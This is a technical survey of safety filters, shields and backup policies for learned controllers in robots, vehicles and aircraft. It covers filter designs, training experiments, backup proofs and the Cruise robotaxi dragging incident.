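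Finding *h* is the hard part, as with a Lyapunov function. The spare distance works because full braking meets the condition whenever *h* is zero or more. The plain distance to the wall wouldn't work, because braking changes the speed at once but the distance only later. As Kim and colleagues point out, a geometric constraint doesn't guarantee that some available action can prevent a later violation.

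### Removing unsafe actions from the list

If the plant has a finite number of states and actions, engineers can work out the safe actions in advance. A filter built this way is usually called a shield. Könighofer and colleagues explain the calculation with their delivery drone, which flies over a grid of cells in wind that can push it off course. The engineer first marks every cell that contains a building. The algorithm then marks any cell where, whichever way the drone flies, the wind could carry it into a marked cell. In one cell beside a building, for example, the drone can head north or east, but the wind can turn either move into a collision. The algorithm repeats this step until there are no more cells to mark. Every unmarked cell then has at least one action that leads to another unmarked cell whatever the wind does, and the shield permits only those actions.

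A pre-shield gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield checks the action the policy proposes and replaces it if it is unsafe. Pre-shielding leaves the final choice to the policy but needs a training algorithm that accepts a list of allowed actions, and several popular algorithms have versions that do. Post-shielding is easier to add to an existing system, but replacing actions complicates training.

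Assuming the worst possible wind can rule out useful routes. A probabilistic shield instead permits an action if the drone, flying as safely as possible afterwards, would have an acceptably small chance of a collision within a set number of steps. But the drone may not fly that safely. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a risky action with a 10 per cent chance of disaster, available at each of four steps, under a limit of 10 per cent for the whole run. The shield permits the action every time, because the agent could still avoid further risk from then on. An agent that takes the risk at all four steps has a 34 per cent chance of disaster. A shield that tracked the risks already taken would prevent this, but such shields tend to be conservative and hard to compute.

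### Three filters built on a backup

A filter can also use a backup policy to avoid the search for a barrier function. Kim and colleagues compare three such designs. Each also needs a backup set and a model for simulating the plant.

Backup Control Barrier Functions correct individual actions. At each step, the filter simulates the backup policy from the current state, though the backup may never actually run, and records the safety margin at several points along the simulated trajectory and at its end. It then solves a quadratic program with a barrier condition for each point. The solution is the policy's action, changed just enough to keep every predicted margin from shrinking too fast.

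Model Predictive Shielding uses the simulation test described earlier to choose between the learned policy and the backup. If the backup could still succeed after the policy acts for one more control interval, the policy acts for that interval. Otherwise the backup takes over, and the previous test has already shown that it can succeed from there.

The third design, gatekeeper, runs the same simulation with a range of switching times and chooses the longest period for which the policy could continue before handing over to the backup. If that period is longer than zero, the policy keeps control, and the filter can count the period down without repeating the search at every step.

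A railway crossing shows why the switching time matters. A car approaches at 10 m/s, no train is near, and the backup policy brakes at 5 m/s², stopping the car in 10 metres. The backup set contains every state in which the car has stopped clear of the tracks, which are 5 metres wide. When the car is 10 metres away, Model Predictive Shielding simulates a tenth of a second of driving followed by braking. The simulated car stops 1 metre onto the tracks, so the filter brakes immediately and the car halts at the edge, which means it will never cross at this speed. The gatekeeper method also simulates later switching times. It finds that after half a second or more of driving, the car would stop on the far side (ignoring its length), so it lets the policy keep driving.

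gatekeeper leaves the policy alone in at least as many states as Model Predictive Shielding because the single switching time that Model Predictive Shielding tests is one of those that gatekeeper tests. If it passes there, gatekeeper finds a period at least that long. Kim and colleagues also prove that gatekeeper accepts every state in the interior of the region where Backup Control Barrier Functions leave the policy's action unchanged. These results compare the filters in the same state. Over a whole journey they lead the plant through different states, so the share of time that the policy keeps control has to come from experiments.

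Kim and colleagues ran two simulations, each with five randomized trials. In the first, a robot had to travel down a corridor while an obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly swept through it at twice the robot's top speed. The backup policy was to retreat into a side pocket. In the second, a car drove along a clear motorway lane, and the backup policy was to move to an empty lane on the far side of another vehicle.

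| | Backup Control Barrier Functions | Model Predictive Shielding | gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the filter chooses | A corrected action | The policy or the backup | How long the policy may continue |
| Policy left alone, corridor | 28.8% | 55.3% | 87.5% |
| Robot reached its goal, corridor | No | No | Yes |
| Policy left alone, motorway | 60.8% | 67.5% | 100% |
| Computing time per decision, corridor | 10.3 ms | 1.3 ms | 10.9 ms, or 1.3 ms in parallel |

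Judging safety by the backup manoeuvre makes a filter overly cautious, as the motorway trials show. Driving straight on was safe, but it would soon have made the backup's lane change impossible, so the first two filters changed lanes unnecessarily. gatekeeper is also overly cautious, though less so, because it too must find a successful backup manoeuvre within its search horizon. With a short horizon or few switching times, it behaves almost like Model Predictive Shielding, and a poor backup policy makes all three filters worse.

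gatekeeper's extra freedom has a price. As the car nears the tracks, there is a stretch where immediate braking would leave it standing on them, so its safety depends on the learned policy driving on as predicted. This is the reliance on the policy that switching at the edge of the recoverable set avoids. In the corridor, gatekeeper looked up to 10 seconds ahead before a 12-second backup manoeuvre, so a test could depend on where the obstacle would be 22 seconds later. Few pedestrians are that predictable.

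### Credit after an override

Filters also affect learning. At each step, a training algorithm typically stores the state, the action, the reward and the next state. After an override, it could store either the action the policy proposed or the one the plant received. Könighofer and colleagues recommend tying the reward to the action the shield chose, because otherwise the learner associates rewards with actions the plant never received.

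Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) tested how training with these corrections affects the policy in *Neural Simplex Architecture*. They trained networks to balance a simulated inverted pendulum, using two learning algorithms for a million steps each. In one version of the training, a backup action replaced every proposed action that would have taken the pendulum outside the recoverable set, and the algorithm learned from the replacement. In the other, the algorithm learned from the bad proposal, with a large penalty, and the backup brought the run to a safe end.

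The team then ran each network from 1,000 starting states and stopped a run at the first unrecoverable proposal. The networks that learned from replacements failed in all 1,000 runs, after about 15 steps on average. Those that learned from penalized proposals completed all 1,000 runs of 500 steps. Using random safe actions as replacements, instead of the backup's actions, did not help.

A network that learns only from safe actions gets no information about its unsafe ones, which explains the direction of the result. The size of the result is less informative about systems that run with a filter, because the test scored the networks without theirs. The two versions also differed in both the credited action and the penalty, and each result comes from a single training run.

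A third option is to credit the proposed action with the outcome, as if the filter were part of the plant. *FAITH* (2026), a method for plants with many state variables, trains its task policy this way and puts no safety term in the reward. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain the drawback in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*. In the car example, the filter changes proposals of 1, 0 and −2 m/s² to −4 m/s². All three earn the same reward, so the algorithm cannot learn that −2 m/s² was closest to acceptable.

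Cao and colleagues propose blending the two controllers instead of switching:

executed action = (1 − *w*) × policy's action + *w* × safe action

The weight *w* rises from 0 towards 1 as the plant approaches danger. Until it reaches 1, different proposals still have different effects, and the policy's random exploration shrinks as the risk grows. A blend of two possible actions always stays within the actuators' limits, but it can be unsafe. For example, averaging a swerve to the left of an obstacle with a swerve to the right means driving straight at it. Their design therefore allows a hard override when a check on the action itself fails.

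### Training with the filter or adding it later

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect filter does not reduce the performance a policy can eventually reach, although engineers have long suspected that filters hold learning back. A perfect filter changes an action only if that action could take the plant out of the viability kernel. It therefore leaves the best safe policy unchanged, and the learner can still find it. No other policy can do better behind the filter, because every action that reaches the plant is safe. An algorithm that would find the best policy in an ordinary environment will therefore find the best safe policy in the filtered one. In the paper's tests on Safety-Gymnasium, training caused no violations, and the final policies matched or beat those trained without a filter.

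The theorem assumes that every episode starts inside the kernel and that neither the plant nor the filter changes over time. It does not cover how long training takes. The hardest assumption to meet is that the filter is perfect, since a filter that relies on a backup policy usually blocks some states that a better controller could survive. With Model Predictive Shielding, for example, the car would never learn to drive over the railway crossing without stopping, however long it trained.

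Könighofer and colleagues trained a drone in a simulated wind, either without a shield or with one that limited the risk of a collision within 20 steps to 0, 3 or 5 per cent. The drone learned faster and received higher rewards with the 3 and 5 per cent shields than with the zero-risk shield or no shield. The zero-risk shield was overcautious and forced the drone to take a long way round a building.

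In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained policies with and without a filter and its associated penalty. The policies chose both an action and how long to wait before the next one, and earned more reward for longer waits, which save communication. The filter predicted the next state and, if the plant was about to tilt too far, substituted a conventional controller and the shortest wait. On a pendulum, a cart balancing a pole and a drone moving in a vertical plane, policies trained without the filter and penalty waited on average only 54 to 79 per cent as long as those trained with them.

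Replacing the filter with a penalty whose weight adjusted itself during training shortened the waits by 21 to 52 per cent and led to a violation rate of up to 35 per cent on the drone. But with a different training algorithm and a more realistic drone with 12 state variables, the penalty matched the filter, with equally long waits and no violations.

*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct comparison between training with a filter and adding it later. Wu and colleagues trained four-legged robots to play a game in which one robot tries to cross a line and the other defends it. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. They first trained a filter against an opponent that tried to make the robot fail, then trained the playing policy with the filter in place. They also trained other policies with four standard methods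 and tested them without the filter and with it added afterwards. The table shows averages over five training runs in simulation, with 31,200 games per entry.

| Training method | Games won, no filter | Games won, filter in use | Games without a violation, no filter | Games without a violation, filter in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the episode at a violation | 68.1% | 46.0% | 69.7% | 69.1% |
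| Fixed penalty | 51.4% | 41.6% | 68.9% | 76.6% |
| Violation budget | 22.3% | 30.6% | 46.9% | 71.4% |
| Violation budget, self-adjusting penalty | 63.0% | 49.5% | 67.6% | 75.7% |
| Trained with the filter | – | 77.5% | – | 87.9% |

Adding the filter after training made three of the four standard policies safer, but it also lowered the win rates of three of the four. The policy trained with episodes that ended at a violation became no safer, and its win rate fell by 22 percentage points, although its results varied widely between training runs. In a second, symmetric game, adding the filter after training changed win rates by at most 7.4 points, and the policy trained with the filter again won the most, at 76.5 per cent. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that policies trained without the filter never learned what it does with unsafe actions, and so keep proposing them.

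A real robot also played against a person, ten times in each role. The policy trained with the filter succeeded in 70 per cent of games in both roles, compared with 50 and 60 per cent respectively for the best alternative. The alternatives ran without the filter, and ten games are too few to distinguish 60 from 70 per cent.

Such comparisons can be unfair to the ordinary method. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tried to reproduce earlier results on safe reinforcement learning in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, and almost all the claimed improvements disappeared once the comparison was fair. Some of the earlier studies had given the safe method easier starting states or tuned only its settings. Others had made the ordinary method learn to carry on after a crash, which is harder than the original task and has no practical use.

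Hamilton and colleagues then trained 880 agents, repeating each set-up with ten random seeds. They tried four filters, two that switched to a backup and two that made the smallest correction that met a barrier condition. One of each kind used a safe region computed in advance, and the other simulated the backup. They also varied the penalties and whether the learner received the corrected action.

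Switching at the edge of a precomputed region helped learning most, which is surprising if the smallest correction should disturb the learner least. A well-designed reward was still essential, so a filter does not make up for a poorly designed one.

The two studies' findings on training algorithms conflict. Hamilton and colleagues found that filters helped PPO, an on-policy algorithm that learns only from its current policy's experience, more than SAC, which reuses old experience. Haroon and colleagues found PPO almost unusable with their filter because it either settled on the shortest wait or kept triggering the filter. They suggest that PPO made poor use of large but rare penalties, which an algorithm that stores past experience can replay many times. Since the tasks and penalties differed, a team would do better to test its own combination than to rely on either result.

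### Does the policy come to depend on the filter?

A policy trained with a safety filter can learn to drive straight at a wall and rely on the filter to brake. Oh and colleagues' theorem does not rule this out. The reward depends only on the executed action, so a policy that leaves the braking to a perfect filter scores as well as one that brakes by itself.

The difference matters when the filter is imperfect, because each override is another chance for it to fail. If the filter fails on one correction in 100,000 and the policy needs ten corrections a second, the filter will fail about once every 2.8 hours.

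Hamilton and colleagues tested each trained agent 100 times, both with the filter and without it, to see whether the agent had come to depend on the filter. They concluded that training with runtime assurance always carries some risk of this dependence. Wu and colleagues did not report how their policy played without the filter, so their results cannot show whether its success depended on constant correction.

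But a policy trained with a filter does not always come to depend on it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a policy learned to steer a drifting car while a filter corrected its actions. At first the filter made heavy corrections, and episodes still ended early because the car strayed too far from its path. Later the policy proposed smoother curves and needed less correction. Haroon and colleagues subtracted 100 from the reward for every override, and by the end of training their SAC policies triggered no overrides in the standard tests.

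Phan and colleagues' Neural Simplex Architecture retrains the learned network after the backup overrides it. While the backup controls the plant, the network keeps proposing actions. The system simulates one step of each proposal, adds a penalty if the step is unrecoverable, and retrains the network on the result. The network should then be less likely to repeat the mistake when it regains control.

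They tried this on a simulated rover, 20 centimetres across, that had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. Its backup braked, turned the rover to a clear heading and drove it away. The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 journeys, which produced about 71,000 retraining updates. The team then tested the network from 1,000 starting points with no safety layer.

| Retraining updates | Journeys with an unrecoverable proposal | Journeys that reached the target |
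|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 865 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 872 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 907 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 970 |

Three million more steps of ordinary training helped less than these 71,000 updates, probably because the updates concentrated on situations where the network was making mistakes. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so the test mostly measured how well the network had learned one course.

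The second experiment simulated an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to a person with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin can push blood glucose dangerously low, and the controller cannot take insulin back, so the backup could only switch off the pump. Phan and colleagues deliberately started with a poorly trained network. The backup stepped in during 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. In a separate test from 1,000 starting states, the original network made an unrecoverable proposal every time, while the retrained network made none. By the 3/*n* rule, the 9,600 runs without an intervention support an intervention rate below about 0.03 per cent for the simulated patient. A real patient's response to insulin differs from the model and changes from day to day.

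A penalty on overrides applies equally to false trips and justified ones, so if the filter is too cautious, the policy learns to stay even further from the edge of the safe region than the filter requires. A team can check for this by comparing performance with and without the penalty, and can check whether the policy depends on the filter by running the policy alone in a simulator.

### When the filter's model is wrong

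A filter passes dangerous actions wherever its model underestimates the danger. Suppose this happens in one state out of 10,000. A policy that visited every state equally often would reach that state once in 10,000 steps on average. But if the fault allows a shortcut, training will favour policies that take it, and the trained policy may pass through the faulty state on every journey.

Whether this happens depends partly on the training environment. If the shortcut causes crashes there and crashes reduce the reward, the policy learns to avoid it. If the simulator contains the same error as the filter, the crash won't occur in training and may first happen on the real plant. Leaving safety out of the reward, as *FAITH* does, makes the policy depend more on the filter being correct.

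Wu and colleagues' results offer some reassurance that training with a filter does not steer the policy into the filter's blind spots. Their filter was a neural network and far from perfect, so a policy steered into its blind spots should have committed more violations than policies trained without it. In the game of attack and defence, the policy trained with the filter committed violations in 12 per cent of games, against 23 to 31 per cent for the others. In the symmetric game the rates were similar, at 10 per cent against 8.5 to 16 per cent. Even so, a filter that lets through violations in 10 to 12 per cent of games cannot be relied on to prevent a catastrophic event.

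Haroon and colleagues found that training pushed policies towards the filter's boundary. When they rewarded long waits heavily, some policies triggered the filter continually, so they reported the best version saved during training instead of the last. They also changed the cart's mass by up to 30 per cent without telling the filter. With the lighter cart, overrides rose to 14 per cent and the average wait fell by 37 per cent, but every run stayed safe. Varying the mass during training removed this sensitivity.

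These experiments test the worry only indirectly. To test it directly, researchers could put a known error into the filter, train one policy with the filter and another without it, and count how often each policy encounters the error.

Engineers can also check the model while the plant is running. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) presents a method called Justified Speculative Control, which uses two monitors derived from a computer-checked proof that a set of control choices is safe. The controller monitor checks that an action belongs to that set. The model monitor checks after each step that the plant moved as the model predicted. If the model predicts that a car will brake at 8 m/s², the car should slow by 0.8 m/s in a tenth of a second. On ice it might slow by only 0.1 m/s, and the model monitor would report a mismatch.

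While the model fits, the learner may choose only actions proven safe. After a mismatch it may choose any action, since the proof no longer supports the restriction. This rule is questionable for a car on ice, where braking gently would still be wiser than speeding up. A variant of the method rewards the learner for returning to conditions that the model describes.

Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simple model of adaptive cruise control. With an accurate model, the filtered policy never crashed from any of the 12,848 starting states in which a crash was avoidable, while ordinary learning crashed from about 10,500 of them. But after 100,000 training steps, the filtered policy kept a steady distance in only 473 cases and fell too far behind in the rest. When random jolts moved the cars closer together at 5 per cent of steps, the filtered policies crashed from 3 to 7 starting states.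 With jolts at half of all steps, the original method crashed from 41 states and the variant with the extra reward from 34, a difference too small to show that the reward helps.

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that starts with a pessimistic model and relaxes it as measurements come in. In one example, a train must stop before a fixed point on the track. Its actual acceleration is the commanded acceleration multiplied by an unknown gain, plus an unknown offset. The shield uses the weakest braking that the current bounds on the gain and offset allow. Suppose the driver can command 1 m/s² of braking, the gain is at least 0.8, and the offset weakens the braking by at most 0.1 m/s². The shield then bases its calculation on 0.7 m/s² of braking and reserves 286 metres for stopping from 20 m/s. If measurements raise the lowest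 possible gain to 0.95 and cut the largest offset to 0.02 m/s², it reserves only 215 metres.

The engineer proves once that the shield is safe for any correct bounds, and statistical rules keep the probability of an incorrect bound below a chosen level. The proof covers only the kinds of uncertainty the engineer wrote into the model. Another version allows for hills, provided that their effect on the train has a known limit and changes gradually along the track, but the version with the gain and offset treats both as constants. If the train runs from dry rails onto wet leaves, the earlier measurements no longer apply, and the shield may already have allowed too high a speed. A model monitor would detect the change when the train next braked, but by then there might be too little track to stop.

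## How is a backup policy designed and verified?

Every monitor and filter described so far depends on the backup policy working once it takes over. Engineers start designing the policy from the safe state, because that state determines what the backup has to do and for how long.

### Safe states

A backup policy is easiest to design for a plant that can stop. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) suggests that a self-driving car steer to the side of the road and stop, and that a drone fly to the closest emergency landing site. Fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so for a group of them the paper suggests flying in circles that do not cross, which gives people time to intervene. The table lists three more plants that need continuous control.

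| Plant | Safe state | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Car | Parked clear of traffic | Indefinitely |
| Drone with rotors | Landed at an emergency site | Indefinitely |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | Circling at a safe height | Until fuel runs low |
| Spacecraft | Solar panels towards the Sun, waiting for instructions | Often weeks, unless a manoeuvre is due |
| Balancing robot | Standing upright on the spot | Until the battery runs low |
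| Patient on an insulin pump | A preset background dose, paused if glucose is low | Hours, until a meal or illness changes the need |

A circling aircraft or a balancing robot stays safe only while its sensors, computer and actuators keep working, so its backup has to survive faults in them that would not endanger a parked car.

The safe state also depends on the phase of the mission. A probe cruising between planets can wait for instructions, but one about to fire its engine to enter orbit would fly past the planet if it waited. A spacecraft approaching a space station needs a different safe state, such as an orbit that carries it clear of the station without further use of the engine.

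A backup policy that is safe for an hour can be dangerous if it runs for a day. In Phan and colleagues' simulation, the backup switches off an insulin pump, which protects against low blood glucose. But a person with type 1 diabetes makes little or no insulin, so without the pump their glucose rises and their blood can become dangerously acidic within hours. A backup that can run longer gives a preset background dose and pauses it only for a limited time.

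Even a plant with an off state may be unsafe to stop at some moments. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, makes this point about industrial robots. A robot arm carrying a hot casting over a walkway, for instance, should put it down before stopping. Gill-Lakhowal recommends withdrawing a robot's permission to act at random points during testing and comparing its behaviour with the approved exit plan.

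### What the proof must cover

To verify a backup, an engineer states a recoverable set and proves three things about it:

- Once the plant is in the safe state, the backup keeps it there.
- From every state in the recoverable set, the backup brings the plant to the safe state without breaking the constraint on the way.
- The backup does both with actions the actuators can deliver, under every disturbance up to a stated size.

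Adhikary and Dey (2026) add a deadline for recovery in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*. They argue that existing design methods guarantee only that the plant will recover eventually.

A two-wheeled balancing robot is small enough to prove all of this by hand. Let *θ* be its lean in radians and *ω* the rate at which the lean changes. Gravity pulls harder the further the robot leans, so for small angles

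rate of change of *ω* = 10*θ* + *u* + *f*

Here *u* is the effect of the motors, which can supply at most 2 radians per second squared in either direction, and *f* is the effect of pushes and bumps, at most 0.05. The robot must never lean more than 0.3 radians, or about 17 degrees.

The backup is the linear controller *u* = −12*θ* − 2*ω*. Putting this into the equation gives

rate of change of *ω* = −2*θ* − 2*ω* + *f*

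The proof uses the Lyapunov function

*V* = *θ*² + (*θ* + *ω*)²

which is zero only when the robot is upright and still. Differentiating it and collecting terms gives

rate of change of *V* = −2*V* + 2(*θ* + *ω*)*f*

Without disturbances, *V* therefore falls by a factor of about 7 every second. To include them, let *r* be the square root of *V*, which measures how far the robot is from standing still. Since *θ* + *ω* can never be larger than *r*,

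rate of change of *r* ≤ −*r* + 0.05

We can now show that every state with *r* ≤ 0.19 is recoverable. At the edge of this region, *r* falls at a rate of at least 0.14 per second, so the robot cannot leave. Its lean is never more than *r*, so it stays within 0.19 radians, well below the limit of 0.3. The backup's command is never more than about 10.2 times *r*, or 1.94, which the motors can deliver. From the edge, *r* drops below 0.06 within 2.6 seconds and stays there. The safe state is a small region around upright, with a lean of at most 3.4 degrees, because no controller could hold the robot perfectly still while people bump into it.

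Motor strength, not the constraint, limits the region here. If the region extended to a lean of 0.3 radians, the backup would sometimes need a command of 3.06. A different controller could not do much better for a robot that starts at rest, because at a lean of 0.2 radians gravity already matches the full strength of the motors. If a weak battery halved that strength, this proof would cover only about half the range of leans, and a monitor that still used the original range would switch to the backup too late.

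The equation also approximates gravity's effect as 10*θ*. The true effect is 10 sin *θ*, which differs by up to 0.011 in this region. The proof still holds if the engineer counts this error as part of the disturbance, which leaves about 0.039 for real pushes. The proof does not cover a steady push of 0.2, but a robot that was upright when the push began would only settle at a lean of 0.1 radians. Lyapunov proofs are often this cautious because they assume the worst disturbance at every instant.

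A real controller updates its command at intervals and holds it constant in between. If *f* is zero, a continuously updated controller reduces *V* by 18 per cent every tenth of a second. With ten updates a second, the guaranteed reduction is only about 7 per cent. Adhikary and Dey's condition for a sampled controller is

*V*(next state) ≤ (1 − *α*) *V*(present state)

where *α* comes from the recovery deadline. To cut *V* to 1 per cent of its value in 20 steps, for example, *α* must be at least 0.21. Their software searches for the controller and the function together, with the aim of covering the largest possible region. It designs separate controllers for several update rates, so that the computer can run a slower one when processing time is short, and restricts the switching between them so that it cannot make the plant unstable.

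The method applies to a plant model linearized around one operating point. The decay condition also leaves out random noise, which Adhikary and Dey model as having no upper limit, so the condition alone cannot rule out a large enough gust. The balancing robot's proof avoids this gap only by assuming a maximum disturbance, which someone must then validate.

### A learned certificate

When no one can find a suitable certificate function by hand, a neural network can supply one, provided that a separate program checks it. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) uses a conventional backup and trains a network only for the certificate function. The network assigns each state a number, and a number of zero or less means that the backup can keep the plant safe from that state. This is correct if every such state satisfies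 the constraint and one step under the backup leads to another state with a number of zero or less.

Training alternates with a search for states that violate either condition. Earlier work searched for these states one at a time, whereas Clement and colleagues search for whole regions of them and retrain the network on samples from those regions. When the search finds no more, an exact verifier checks the entire domain and returns either a proof or another counterexample. States missed by the search don't weaken the guarantee, because the network is accepted only if the verifier returns a proof.

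For a simulated robot arm with six state variables, the new method certified 70 per cent of the states from which the backup was safe in simulation, compared with 49 per cent for the older method. It took 29 minutes on average instead of 2 hours 13 minutes. For a cart balancing a pole, it was four times faster but certified only 45 per cent of such states, slightly fewer than the older method. A monitor using that certificate would intervene earlier than necessary in many states.

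The proof applies to a neural network that approximates the plant, and Clement and colleagues assume the approximation is exact. They suggest that a safety margin could account for the error, but did not include one. The proof therefore did not guarantee safety in their test on a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car, because the verified model kept the width of the free corridor constant, while the simulator had obstacles, disturbances and a steering delay of 0.11 seconds. The main controller collided in all five runs, and the backup driving alone collided in four. The car completed all five runs when the safety filter chose between them.

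A backup with a valid proof should not collide from a certified state, so the four collisions mean those runs either started outside the certified region or broke the model's assumptions. The filter also applied the brakes when the predicted state was outside the region, and braking was not part of the verified backup. Five runs without a collision are evidence only that the collision rate is below about 45 per cent. The team also drove a physical car around six obstacles on a previously unseen track, which is encouraging but adds little statistical evidence.

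### A learned backup

Some plants have no conventional controller that can keep them safe. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train the backup itself, alongside the task policy. The backup receives no reward for the task and a penalty of 1 if the plant ever enters an unsafe state. The penalty is the same no matter when this happens, so minimizing its expected value minimizes the probability of ever entering an unsafe state.

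Before each action, the shield estimates the probability of disaster if the plant takes that action and then follows the backup. It allows the action if this probability is below that step's allowance, and the allowances over the whole run add up to the total acceptable risk. For a limit of 1 per cent over 1,000 steps, each step could have an allowance of one in 100,000. Because the total is fixed, the task policy cannot keep taking the same risk, as it could with Könighofer and colleagues' probabilistic shield. The guarantee does not depend on the task policy. The backup only has to be safe enough from the starting states, but training it further lets the shield allow more actions.

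All of this depends on estimating the risk correctly. Goodall and Belardinelli assume that any unacceptable risk shows up within a known number of steps. For example, a car that is too close to an obstacle to stop will soon hit it. If they also know the plant's transition probabilities, they can calculate the risk and enforce the limit from the start of training. Otherwise, they either estimate the probabilities by counting what happens after each action or learn the risk directly.

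The counting method has a guarantee, but only after a very large number of trials. For each combination of state and action, the required number grows as

(*H*/*ε*)² × the number of states

where *H* is the number of steps to look ahead and *ε* is the permitted error in the risk. With 100 states, 10 steps and an error of one in 1,000, this comes to ten billion visits to every combination, before a logarithmic factor and an unknown constant. Those combinations include the dangerous actions that the shield exists to prevent. When the system learns the risk directly, the guarantee applies only once learning has converged.

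In four small test environments with known probabilities, the required chance of a safe episode ranged from 95 to 99 per cent. The method met the requirement in three and reached 95.1 per cent against a target of 96 in the fourth, a shortfall within the measurement error. A version for larger problems predicts risk with a learned model of the environment. It kept violations low in the video game Seaquest, but its guarantee holds only if the learned model is accurate, which nobody has proved. For a plant where one disaster in 100 episodes is unacceptable, the method is better suited to finding a promising backup policy than to certifying one.

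### Black-Box Simplex

Mehmood and colleagues avoid the need to prove anything about the backup policy in advance. Their Black-Box Simplex design checks each plan the backup produces, much as Sha's sorting program checks the output of an unverified sort. The system always holds one stored plan that has already passed the check, and at each step it does the following:

1. The main controller proposes an action.
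2. The backup produces a plan that starts with this action and then tries to make the plant safe.
3. A decision module simulates the plan. If the plan is safe forever, it replaces the stored plan.
4. The plant carries out the first command of the stored plan, and the module removes that command.

To be safe forever, a plan must end with a command that the plant can repeat indefinitely, such as keeping the brakes on. If the new plan fails the check, or the check takes too long, the plant keeps following the old one. Safety follows by induction because the system starts with a safe plan and replaces it only with another safe plan, so it always has one to follow, even if both controllers behave badly.

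A module that rejected every new plan would meet this safety guarantee, so Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the main controller keeps full control under three conditions: it proposes only recoverable actions, the backup always finds a safe plan when one exists, and the module recognizes every safe plan. A poor backup therefore reduces performance but does not make the system unsafe.

Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated F-16s. The aircraft started evenly spaced around a circle at 807 feet per second, and the main controller flew each one straight towards the opposite side, so that all would meet in the middle. The backup used neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The researchers had good reason not to trust these networks. The networks' developers had compressed them from a table of hundreds of gigabytes, most earlier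 analysis had covered only two aircraft, and their turn commands did not allow for the time an F-16 needs to roll before it turns.

The team required a separation of at least 1,500 feet, three times the usual threshold for a near mid-air collision. The table compares using the networks directly with checking their plans.

| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks used directly | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
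|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, both versions were safe, and Black-Box Simplex let the aircraft fly closer to their intended straight lines. With fifteen, the aircraft fell into a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed. The composed system had 240 state variables, far too many for the grid methods described earlier.

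The last case cleared the limit by only half a foot, which was enough because the simulation predicted the aircraft's motion exactly. In real flight, the 1,500 feet would have to include a margin for wind and model error. Mehmood and colleagues handled such uncertainty in a separate test with seven simulated robots, whose dynamics were much simpler than an F-16's. They computed every position each robot might reach, which took about 2 milliseconds. In the same set-up without uncertainty, the backup once produced a plan in which two robots' paths crossed. The module rejected it and used the stored plan to bring all seven robots to safety.

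The F-16 check also covered only collisions between the simulated aircraft. It counted a plan as safe forever if the plan ended with the aircraft nearly level and moving apart, on the assumption that they would then fly straight. At their altitude of 1,000 feet, a real aircraft that kept flying straight would eventually meet a hill or another aircraft that was not following the plan.

Computing time also limits how far ahead plans can be checked. The team's laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. If it simulated fifteen in turn, it could check only about 7 seconds of flight in the 2 seconds between decisions, but crossing the circle took nearly two minutes. Checking longer plans would require faster code or parallel processors. A late check would not cause a collision, but the aircraft would follow old plans more often.

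Black-Box Simplex suits plants that a computer can simulate much faster than real time, and it lets engineers replace the backup without a new proof. Engineers still have to verify the decision module, validate the plant model and supply the first safe plan. An analytical proof takes more work in advance but leaves less to compute during operation.

### Takeovers based on a wrong estimate

Each of these guarantees also assumes that the safety layer estimates the plant's state correctly. In the next two cases, automation did harm because its estimate was wrong. One system was a robotaxi's response to a collision, and the other was a handling function on an airliner with human pilots and no learned controller. Neither was a proved backup policy like those described above.

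On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. Cruise (2024) published an investigation it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. The Cruise car hit the pedestrian at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. A twentieth of a second later it started moving again to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

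Pulling over and stopping is also the safe plan that Mehmood and colleagues suggest for a car. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the software chose between pulling over and staying put based on who or what was involved, where the car was hit and how severe the impact seemed. Just before the impact, the car's lidar could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore estimated that she was beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact, for which the response was to pull over. The car would have made an emergency stop for a frontal impact.

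The car was already in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was meant to end, but a mislabelled lane edge in its map kept the software from accepting the position. Exponent found no contributing hardware or software faults. When identifying what the car had hit, the software cautiously treated everything except vehicles and other large objects as a vulnerable person, but it had no equally cautious rule for uncertainty about where that person was.

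The car stopped because one wheel's rotation no longer matched the others'. The software classified this as a malfunction and ended the manoeuvre, though it still did not detect the person underneath. It did so about 4 seconds after the car moved off, and the car took another 3 seconds to stop. Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

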